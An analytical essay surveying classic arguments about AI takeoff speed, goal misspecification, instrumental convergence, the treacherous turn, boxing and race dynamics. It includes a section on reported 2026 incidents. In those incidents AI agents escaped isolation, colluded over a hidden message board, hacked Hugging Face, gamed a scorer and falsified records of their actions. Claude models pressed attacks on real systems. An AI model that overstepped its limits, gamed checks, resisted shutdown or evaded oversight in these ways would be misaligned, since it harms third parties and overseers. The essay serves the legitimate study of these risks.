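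Karnofsky expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence, a team of people and computers would pass human ability before a computer did so alone. He thought that long before anyone built an AGI, such a team would probably have tools that made the institute's research obsolete, or would control some technology powerful enough to make it irrelevant.

Karnofsky also expected AGI to work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. The program would predict the results of each possible action, rank them and report the best one to its user. He did not rule out that such a program could arrive suddenly, since computers had passed people at arithmetic almost overnight once engineers knew how to make them do it. He thought a greedy owner with a week's lead might take over the world. But because a person would be giving the orders, he considered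 research into making an independent AI friendly irrelevant.

Tallinn divided such systems into three kinds. If a system could not predict the effects of changing its own code, it was no more capable than its makers and there was no takeoff. If it could predict them and made the changes, the result was the familiar runaway. If it could predict them but did not make the changes, the situation was unstable, because anyone could attach a simple "master" program that queried it for the best action and carried it out. Competition would encourage this, since waiting for a person to read the system's answers wastes time. Tallinn thought Karnofsky's scenario, as he understood it, probably had less than a 1% chance. Karnofsky said Tallinn's summary was not exactly his position.

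Amodei was sceptical for another reason. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, but Amodei thought concepts such as "friendly AI" would most likely not apply to what happened.

Karnofsky was right that people would find AI very useful as an assistant before it could do much research alone, but he underestimated how willing they would be to let it act. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", though Google had announced its self-driving car project seven months earlier. Developers now sell AI agents that act on their own conclusions. He also argued that people had worked out the methods behind nearly all superhuman programs, including chess programs, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess from the rules alone.

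### Christiano's test

Christiano made a simpler argument in 2018. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. A slightly worse AGI would still be extremely useful, so it should transform the economy and speed up AI research before full AGI exists.

To make this testable, he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled in a single year. The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise the test would be almost impossible to fail, since a year in which output doubles normally belongs to a four-year period in which it at least doubled. If output doubles every *n* years, annual growth is 2^(1/*n*) − 1:

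| Output doubles every | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years (about the present rate) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Suppose annual economic growth rises from 3% to 10%, 20%, 25% and 30% in successive years, then jumps to 100%. Output more than doubles in the four years before the jump, so this takeoff counts as slow, even though the economy would go from ordinary growth to doubling annually in only five years. Developers and governments could use those years to test weaker systems and correct mistakes.

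Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He argued that before any AI is great at improving AI, another will be mediocre at it and will already have sped up research, so growth would run away without starting suddenly. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule that worse versions come first. He also put the chance of a fast takeoff at one in three, so he thought AI could well be another exception.

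### How often technology jumps

Christiano's rule is partly a claim about history, and a study by the research group AI Impacts, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), gives some idea of how often it fails. The researchers looked at 37 technological trends (38 in the closing summary) and measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress it equalled. They found ten events clearly equal to more than a century each and five equal to between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 looked like jumps of at least ten years, but in trends too unclear to be sure.

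About a third of the trends had at least one century-sized jump, and on average these jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The researchers had picked trends where they suspected jumps, so a third is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Large jumps averaged one per thousand years of trend. That rate may be too low for modern technology, since most jumps came after 1800, although better records since then could explain part of the difference.

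Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a sudden jump. Weight for weight, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

Flight across the Atlantic is a more useful comparison for AI, because the jump came from gradual progress. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but ships kept the record for crossing the ocean because no plane could fly far enough. In 1919 a plane crossed without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI could produce a similar jump if systems were of little use until they could do a whole job. Christiano assumes they would be useful well before that.

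The study covered only two AI trends, and neither had a substantial jump. Computer chess improved so steadily that a 2008 result stood out for being four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate for large jumps extremely low and finds no convincing argument that AI will be different, but leaves the question open.

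Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether any single system would make the jump. In his picture, companies build many narrow AI services, for jobs such as translation or chip design, which together come to cover everything a general system could do. Some of the services speed up AI research, but no single agent rewrites itself. The essay site Reducing Suffering describes a related debate about whether narrow AI becomes qualitatively different at some fairly definite point. Large language models conflict with part of Drexler's picture, since a single model can translate, program and do much else. But AI has entered AI research one task at a time, which fits his picture better.

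### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in late 2021, first in written comments and then in a shared chat. Astral Codex Ten later collected the exchanges. Christiano stood by his test. Yudkowsky expected AI progress to be discontinuous, and thought that even smooth progress might not show up in economic output. He thought regulators could hold back useful systems for years, and said, apparently seriously, that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. An AI with hostile goals might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win.

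Yudkowsky also returned to his comparison with apes. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated about seven million years ago, a little over 1% of the time since complex animals appeared. The same share of the history of AI research, counted from 1955, is about one year. If AI followed the same course, it would go from chimpanzee level, where it could hardly double the world economy, to human level in a year, and Christiano's test would fail.

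Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make their systems useful and would not pass up easy gains. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, but he didn't think it showed that an almost-general system would arrive much earlier and have much of the impact. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the ape comparison deserves little weight, which seems right.

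The two sides disagreed about how long AI would stay mediocre at improving itself. Yudkowsky agreed that a mediocre self-improver would come before a great one, but thought it might be only a month or even an hour earlier, because feedback loops can change behavior abruptly, as Fermi's nuclear pile did. Christiano's side could point to Codex, an OpenAI model that already helped researchers write code. If AI can do a small part of the research now and a larger part later, there is no obvious point at which progress would suddenly jump. Yudkowsky's view requires a long period in which better AI barely helps with research, followed by a short one in which it takes over, and he gave no specific evidence for that pattern.

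Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed to look for predictions about the next five years that could test whose model worked better. This was difficult because both thought AI could eventually improve itself far faster than people could improve it, and both expected fairly steady progress in the near future. Yudkowsky thought things would go on steadily until everyone suddenly died, and that until then the world would look the same whichever of them was right. Christiano offered to forecast jobs, revenue or benchmark scores, but Yudkowsky did not think any of these tracked the abilities that mattered.

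The GPT language models, for example, roughly continued an existing trend in how well programs predicted a standard set of English text. The essayist Gwern pointed out that nobody could have told from those benchmark scores when a model would become useful. A sudden practical change can therefore happen while scores improve steadily, and predicting it would require more information than the scores provide.

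Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's test a 69% chance of coming true, about four points less than before the exchange.

A few months later Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed to bet on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won.

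At those odds, the result was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's. Someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky's judgement about twice as much, at least on questions of this kind. But the bet was about how soon AI would reach a certain level, so it could not show whether progress would be smooth. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold.

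## Why was advanced AI expected to be hard to control?

The speed of takeoff would matter much less if people could count on a very capable system to do what they wanted. The early writers thought they could not. Their argument has four premises:

1. A system can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal.
2. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to keep running and to gain resources.
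3. People find it hard to specify the goals they actually want a system to have.
4. A system that understands its position may behave well until it no longer needs to.

If all four are true, a developer could build a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal, find no problems in testing, and discover the mistake only when the system was strong enough to resist correction. This could happen even if the system were neither malicious nor conscious.

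### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence and final goals are independent, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and "final goal" to mean one that a system pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence could therefore devote all its ability to counting grains of sand or calculating digits of pi.

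Bostrom argued that a very intelligent machine could still pursue a goal like counting sand, though people often assume at first that it would realize the goal is pointless. He cited David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, so learning a moral truth need not change what a system does. Even if Hume was wrong, a machine could be a superb planner and lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp moral truths. Bostrom also borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning how to satisfy it.

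Ben Goertzel, who builds AGI systems and agreed with Bostrom on many other points, objected that the thesis concerns only what is possible "in principle". In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015), he noted that thermodynamics also allows, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody worries about that. He argued that people will build and teach real AI systems, so these systems will not be random picks from all possible minds.

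Bostrom had already granted much of this in a footnote, writing that the thesis covers what is logically possible, not what is easy to build. The thesis is a good answer to the claim that intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but it does not establish how likely a real system is to behave badly.

### Survival and resources

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, used a chess-playing robot to show how a harmless goal could lead to harmful behaviour. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, he argued that without very careful design such a robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. The robot couldn't play chess while switched off, and more hardware would help it play better.

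Suppose the robot values only playing chess, and expects to play 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. Stopping that person would take the time of ten games, so the robot expects 990 games if it resists and none if it complies. A built-in penalty for disobedience would change its choice only if the penalty outweighed 990 games.

Omohundro thought the reasoning was simple enough for a child to understand. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he recalled that he had expected listeners to start working out how to design safe systems, but that some stood up red in the face and screamed.

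Bostrom called such aims convergent instrumental goals, because systems with very different final goals would find them useful. His list included survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a modest final goal may have an incentive to pursue them. An agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and then keep gathering resources to check the count again, as long as no other action would serve its goal better.

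He also gave exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others, and one without an easy way to expand might not try. Omohundro defined the drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he did not think them inevitable either.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model of the idea in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* because the earlier arguments were mostly philosophical. They repeat an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine uses up the Earth to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checked code, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The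 result shows that a system can be good enough to prove the hypothesis without treating the proof as the only thing that matters. It did not test Minsky's scenario, because he imagined a machine that cared about nothing else and could take whatever it needed.

Goertzel objected that nobody knew whether Bostrom's "wide range" of goals meant 90% of likely AI systems or 0.01%. He compared the theory to a dog's prediction that all future super-dogs will mainly want sex, meat and a field to run in. He also thought that if powerful systems did compete, those willing to build successors quite unlike themselves might beat those that held on to their own identity or goals. That weakens the argument that AI systems would try to preserve themselves, but a system trying to create the most powerful possible successor would still want a lot of resources.

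### Specifying the goal

Wiener had already warned that people must be sure of the purpose they put into a machine. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave examples of what he called perverse instantiation, in which a system achieves the stated goal in a way its makers would hate. If they told it to make people smile, it might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If they told it not to interfere directly with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they asked it to make people happy, it might put electrodes in their pleasure centres.

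Omohundro described a version of this problem that doesn't require superintelligence. If programmers tell a chess robot to maximize the number in its register of games won, it can increase the number directly instead of winning games. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. Researchers call this reward hacking.

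Goertzel thought perverse instantiation was a problem only for simple designs, in which programmers write down exactly what the machine should maximize. He thought an AI might instead absorb human values by interacting with people. Modern language models partly support his view, since they learn from human writing and can easily explain why someone who asks an AI to make people smile doesn't want it to paralyse their faces. Bostrom answered that a system might understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it. Developers now shape goals mostly by rewarding behaviour in training, so it matters a lot what a system learns when they reward the wrong thing.

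### The treacherous turn

Bostrom doubted that testing would reveal whether an AI had the wrong goal. In what he called the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so better as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to pursue its own goals openly. He had described the mechanism in 2012, using the example of a system whose goal is to get digits of pi. The system may find that helping people is the best way to get them. If it later expects to get more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

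Such a system would make test results uninformative. Suppose a developer thinks a new system is as likely as not to have a dangerous goal. If every safe system passes the test and nine out of ten dangerous ones fail, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 50% to about 9%. If every dangerous system recognizes the test and behaves well, the chance stays at 50% no matter how many times the new system passes.

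Goertzel accepted that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested experimenting on systems less intelligent than people to find out when such turns occur. This is sensible because a successful turn requires several abilities, such as predicting what overseers will do and hiding a plan from them, and a system might well attempt a turn before it was good at all of them.

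### Do goals and abilities come apart?

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a more fundamental criticism in a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the classic arguments, somebody usually builds an intelligent machine first and gives it a goal afterwards. In machine learning, the same training process produces both the intelligence and the goal. If a cleaning robot smashed the furniture, its makers would have to improve its goals and its skills together before they had a good cleaning robot.

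Garfinkel also distrusted arguments based on the number of possible goals. Most possible aeroplane designs would leave at least one window open, but we can't infer from this what engineers actually build. Dario Amodei of Anthropic later criticized the classic arguments on related grounds.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, raised similar doubts in an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He did not think future systems would divide neatly into an objective and an intelligence that serves it. Training gives a system habits that tended to earn reward, and the system acts on those habits without calculating which action would earn the most. Similarly, evolution shaped people to have children, but few of us try to have as many as possible. Shah claimed only that this made the original arguments less certain, not that it made AI safe.

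The main reply is that training goals and abilities together helps only as far as developers can tell good behaviour from bad. If their scoring is flawed, training can make a system better both at its work and at exploiting the flaw. A system that has learned habits can also have goals. Shah thought that if current techniques produced AGI within two decades, there was about a 70% chance that it would be a "mesa-optimizer", a system that training has led to pursue goals of its own, which may differ from the ones its developers rewarded. Garfinkel's criticism therefore removes most of the reason to treat the danger as the default, but does not rule it out.

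### Limiting AI or shaping its goals

In his book, Bostrom sorted the proposed solutions into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by confining it to an isolated computer, limiting its intelligence, or installing tripwires that shut it down if it misbehaves. Motivation selection shapes its goals, for example by giving it rules or modest ambitions, or by having it work out what people would want on reflection.

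The early writers doubted that restrictions would control a capable system with the wrong goal, because it would have a reason to get around them. Omohundro argued that if a system's makers tried to stop it from improving itself by denying it access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they made it feel a sort of nausea at the thought of changing itself, it might build another system to make the changes. He compared adding more restrictions to a game of whack-a-mole and thought it hopeless.

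The people guarding a confined AI were another weak point. In 2002 Yudkowsky twice played a confined AI in a text conversation, and both times he persuaded the person playing its guard to let it out. He kept the conversations private, so they are weak evidence, but they convinced many of his readers that isolation would fail if anyone could talk to the system. A machine that can't affect anything outside its box is also not much use. Bostrom thought limits could help while developers worked on a system's goals, but would not hold a superintelligence permanently.

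Shaping a system's goals isn't necessarily easier. Developers still have to specify the right goals and check that the system has them, and a system that behaved well only until it was strong enough to resist correction (a "treacherous turn") would pass the check.

### One attempt or many

In a fast takeoff, developers would have to get the system's goals right on the first attempt, and earlier tests would be little help. If a system went from harmless to unstoppable in a week, the version they tested a month earlier would have been much weaker, and might have cooperated only because it was weak.

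Shah expected a gradual takeoff and was much more optimistic. He told AI Impacts that there was very roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those already worried about it did nothing more. He was optimistic mainly because he expected systems to fail in smaller ways first and developers to learn from those failures. He also thought developers had good reason to be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else.

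Shah agreed that if AI did cause extinction, deception would almost certainly be involved. But he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system deceiving people. He also expected systems to become easier to understand as they improved, because they would use more of the concepts people use, including deception.

Shah's critics expected developers to patch the visible fault, release the system again and hope the patch was enough. Shah disagreed, pointing to the large amount of research that followed once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example also supports his critics, because it shows that developers may leave a known fault in place when the system is useful enough.

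His interviewer, Asya Bergal, suggested that developers might also misread a failure and deploy a bigger system with the same fault, better hidden. Shah thought it would be strange if nobody noticed a system deliberately hiding information, and he expected people to investigate when they noticed it. He admitted that he had no particular argument that they couldn't miss it.

### The incidents of 2026

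In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection live. Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were reckless, continuing the task even when this could do harm.

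The most worrying case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of its session with stronger hints that the outside systems were real, it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In the four cases, Anthropic found no concealment, no cooperation between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task.

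The OpenAI incident was larger. In July 2026, agents taking a very difficult hacking test were each supposed to work alone and offline. Instead, they contacted one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents reached the internet without authorization. The independent investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, give that figure as the number of agents that shared an unauthorized message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

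Both companies' cases support the premise that goals are hard to specify. Anthropic's instructions did not state which systems were off limits. At OpenAI, agents found a general way to cheat on the test within hours, then spent days trying to make their answers look legitimate to an automated scorer. They were mistaken about how the scorer worked, so none of this improved their results. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, as would be expected if the scoring had a flaw.

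The evidence on convergent goals is mixed. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. That is close to what Omohundro predicted. However, several agents ended their own runs early so that others could learn from the result, which is the opposite of self-preservation. Bostrom had allowed for this, writing that a program that can easily copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something keeps pursuing its goals.

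None of the incidents was a treacherous turn. The agents at OpenAI did try to falsify records of their own actions, but mainly to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". There is no sign that any of them was waiting for a better opportunity. The incidents also neither support nor refute the orthogonality thesis, which concerns superintelligent systems with strange final goals, because these systems were less capable and were trying to succeed on tests that people had set.

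Anthropic's cases are weak evidence against capability limits, because the isolation was never in place. The company believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. OpenAI had restrictions in place, but its agents worked around them. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

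The failures arrived before a catastrophe, as Shah had predicted, but OpenAI was slow to learn from them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board. They fixed the faults they knew of and resumed testing, and by July 8 agents had built a new board. OpenAI strengthened its test security again after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents escaped again in September and the company paused training a second time.

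Anthropic also misread its failures at first. In July it described three of the incidents as closer to operational mistakes, partly because it had taken the models' statements about being in a simulation at face value. It withdrew that judgement after a longer investigation. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The lower rate may not mean that the newer models are safer, because they acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the test was simulated, and nobody knows how they would behave in a real system.

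Cotra, one of the investigators of the OpenAI incident, doubts that the next warning will be as clear. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that the agents were not trying very hard to hide from people, but could easily have hidden if they had focused on human investigators instead of the scorer. Later agents may hide their actions better, and she worries that companies "could paper over these problems" before then.

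## What dangers were seen in a race to build it first?

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in its system can stop to fix it, but it may lose its lead if a rival is close behind. The early writers thought the developer would be strongly tempted to carry on, because the winner might gain much more than market share.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

A project with a decisive strategic advantage could take over the world and form what Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom (2005) wrote in *What is a Singleton?* that such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else.

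Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form eventually, and he saw advantages in a good one. It could end arms races, for example, because it would have no rivals. The drawback was that "all the eggs are in one basket". If an ordinary state ruins its economy, people can leave, and its neighbours can overtake it or show it a better example. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever.

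A project with a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike. Instead, the American government offered in 1946 to put nuclear technology under a United Nations agency. Stalin refused because other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union there. It is also doubtful that the early bombs would have been decisive. A reader commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

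In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an AI would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. He gave several reasons why people might hold back, including that most dislike gambling everything they have and that members of a group that seizes power have to worry about a smaller faction then seizing it from them. An AI might not mind the gamble and, if it were a single agent, would have no factions.

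### How long a lead is enough?

Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The gap between the two countries ranged from about one month for human spaceflight to five years for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. A six-month lead in AI would fall within that range, and takeoff speed would largely determine how much advantage it gave.

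If a takeoff multiplies AI ability by 1,000 at a steady exponential rate over *T* months, a leader that starts six months before its rival will be 1,000^(6/*T*) times as capable as the rival when the rival starts, as long as *T* is at least six. If *T* is less than six, the leader will have finished its takeoff before the rival starts.

| Length of takeoff | Leader's ability when the rival starts |
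|---|---|
| Ten years | 1.4 times the rival's |
| One year | 32 times |
| One month | 1,000 times |

In the ten-year takeoff, the leader has the kind of edge one company often has over another. In the one-month takeoff, the leader could use its superintelligence to prevent its rival from ever starting. This contrast doesn't depend on the factor of 1,000, which is arbitrary. Even with a factor of a million, the leader's edge in the ten-year case would be only about twofold.

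Assuming a steady rate of progress also understates the leader's advantage if progress accelerates. Bostrom imagined a one-year takeoff in which a system takes nine months to reach the crossover, where it starts to do most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached the crossover.

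Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that even a gradual takeoff could let one project dominate. He had in mind a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Within months he found an important flaw in one of his main arguments, and in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he explained the flaw and gave an improved version of the argument. The argument that one project could dominate is therefore much stronger if takeoff is fast.

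Christiano doubted that a small project could dominate without an abrupt jump. In a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*, he noted that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology still tends to do research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. A reader objected that the team might only have to defeat the world's armies, or could steal what it needed. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than to lose their own to it. However, his estimate depends heavily on the project's budget, and a project that started with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase.

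### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal model of the race. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

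Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The authors call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead in capability by *d*. The rival can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the leader's safety. It gains by doing so if winning at that level is worth more to it than letting the leader win:

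**_s_ − _d_ > _s_(1 − _e_)**, or **_s_ > _d_/_e_**

The leader can therefore raise its safety level to about *d*/*e*, or to the maximum of 1 if *d*/*e* is higher, without giving its rival a reason to race.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without giving its rival a reason to overtake, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the limit rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The rival then expects a payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win, and slightly less than 0.3 if it overtakes. If the leader raised safety to 0.8, the rival would expect 0.4 from holding back and almost 0.5 from overtaking. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution. Both teams fully understand the danger throughout, and the risk comes entirely from their competition.

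Armstrong and colleagues also worked out how the risk depends on the number of teams and on what they know. To see the effect, suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, so that ability can matter more than cutting corners, which gains a team at most 1. With enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
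|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous as more teams join and as teams learn more about each other's capability and their own. A team that knows neither can't tell whether the race is close. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones cut corners on safety. If they also know every other team's, even a strong leader will cut corners when its nearest rival is close.

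There are exceptions. When ability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams that cut corners are then less likely to win.

In 2013 the authors thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores for most of their models, which puts them nearer the bottom row. Hiding the scores might not help because, as the authors acknowledged, secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another.

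Their main advice was to reduce enmity and encourage teams to merge. OpenAI later offered a similar remedy when it promised to stop competing with a project close to AGI. Bostrom also suggested that companies buy shares in one another, but Brundage complained that Bostrom's book did not explain how to make this happen in a competitive market.

### Rules, reputation and shared research

Brundage also doubted the model, arguing in a contribution to *Superintelligence 28* that it was probably too simple to fit reality. Customers might reward careful companies, many researchers cared about safety for its own sake, and a system that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

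Some of these changes can be added to the model, and they make a large difference. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster was 70%. If a regulator made both teams keep safety at 0.5 or above, the leader could raise its own to almost 0.8 and still win, which would cut the chance of disaster to about 20%. If the teams instead shared safety research that halved how much precautions slowed them down, the leader could set its safety at 0.6 and still win, and the chance would be 40%. A reputation for safety that brought in money and staff would have a similar effect.

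These remedies have limits. A national regulator can't bind a foreign rival. Customers can only punish faults they notice, so they would have no reason to avoid a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to misbehave.

The model also leaves out what the winner does with its power, so a team that builds a perfectly safe system and uses it to rule everyone else counts as a success. Merging all the teams would end the race but put a single organization in charge of the technology. Someone who fears tyranny more than accidents could reasonably prefer several competing projects, even if they were less safe.

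### Would openness help?

Publishing AI research seems like a good way to stop one group from monopolizing it. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, and its early commitment to openness was controversial. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered what would happen if developers promptly released their source code, algorithms and ideas.

He expected more teams to have nearly the best AI, because the main remaining differences between them would be in computing power and data. The leader would then have less time to spare for safety. If it needed six months to build and test controls after finishing the rest of the system, a less careful team might overtake it. The same could happen if a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more teams were near the front, the more likely at least one would go ahead without adequate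 safeguards.

In the race model, this means a smaller gap, *d*. If openness cut *d* from 0.3 to 0.1 while enmity stayed at 0.5, the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 80%. But openness might also reduce enmity, since a team that expects to share the benefits has less reason to mind losing. Enmity would have to fall to about 0.17 to bring the chance of disaster back to 40%.

Openness can reassure rivals in this way only if they believe it will last. Bostrom noted that a developer could avoid most of the danger by publishing freely while advanced AI was far off and becoming secretive near the end. But if everyone knew it could do this, its early openness would do little to convince rivals that it would share later.

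Bostrom thought openness might not prevent a monopoly. If hardware were plentiful and only one idea were missing, a small team could add that idea to everyone else's published work and win the race. If research were secret, the team would have to discover everything itself, which would favour large organizations. Bostrom also doubted that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. They might share the same flaw if they all descended from the same published code. Competition among them might also fail to protect people, just as competition among humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once lived alongside them.

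He was more positive about other kinds of openness. He thought developers should share safety techniques and be frank about their goals and governance. He also wanted outsiders to help with safety work, partly because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Publishing capabilities would help society prepare but might intensify the race. These distinctions are more useful than a general argument for or against openness, because a company can publish its safety methods and keep its model secret.

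### Races between countries

Bostrom expected governments to take over projects that seemed close to a takeoff, and much of the later argument is about the United States and China. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing. In the section of *Situational Awareness* titled "The Free World Must Prevail", he predicted that superintelligence and robot factories would give the leading country a decisive military advantage within years, perhaps with billions of drones.

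The race model partly supports him, because a bigger lead allows more safety. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.8 brings the chance of disaster down to 20%. But if both countries speed up, the lead may not grow. Telling each of them that defeat would be intolerable also raises enmity.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the research organization RAND, includes one by Sarah Kreps on how faster AGI development could make relations between rival powers more stable. This is compatible with the race model, which deals with accidents, not war, but it means that a policy could reduce the danger of accidents while increasing the danger of war, or the reverse.

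Others want to slow down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Bostrom now favours a much shorter delay. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes his proposal to develop AI quickly until it is highly capable, then pause briefly before full deployment so that researchers can study the actual system and make rapid progress on safety. He thinks very long delays are rarely worthwhile, because people go on suffering and dying in the meantime.

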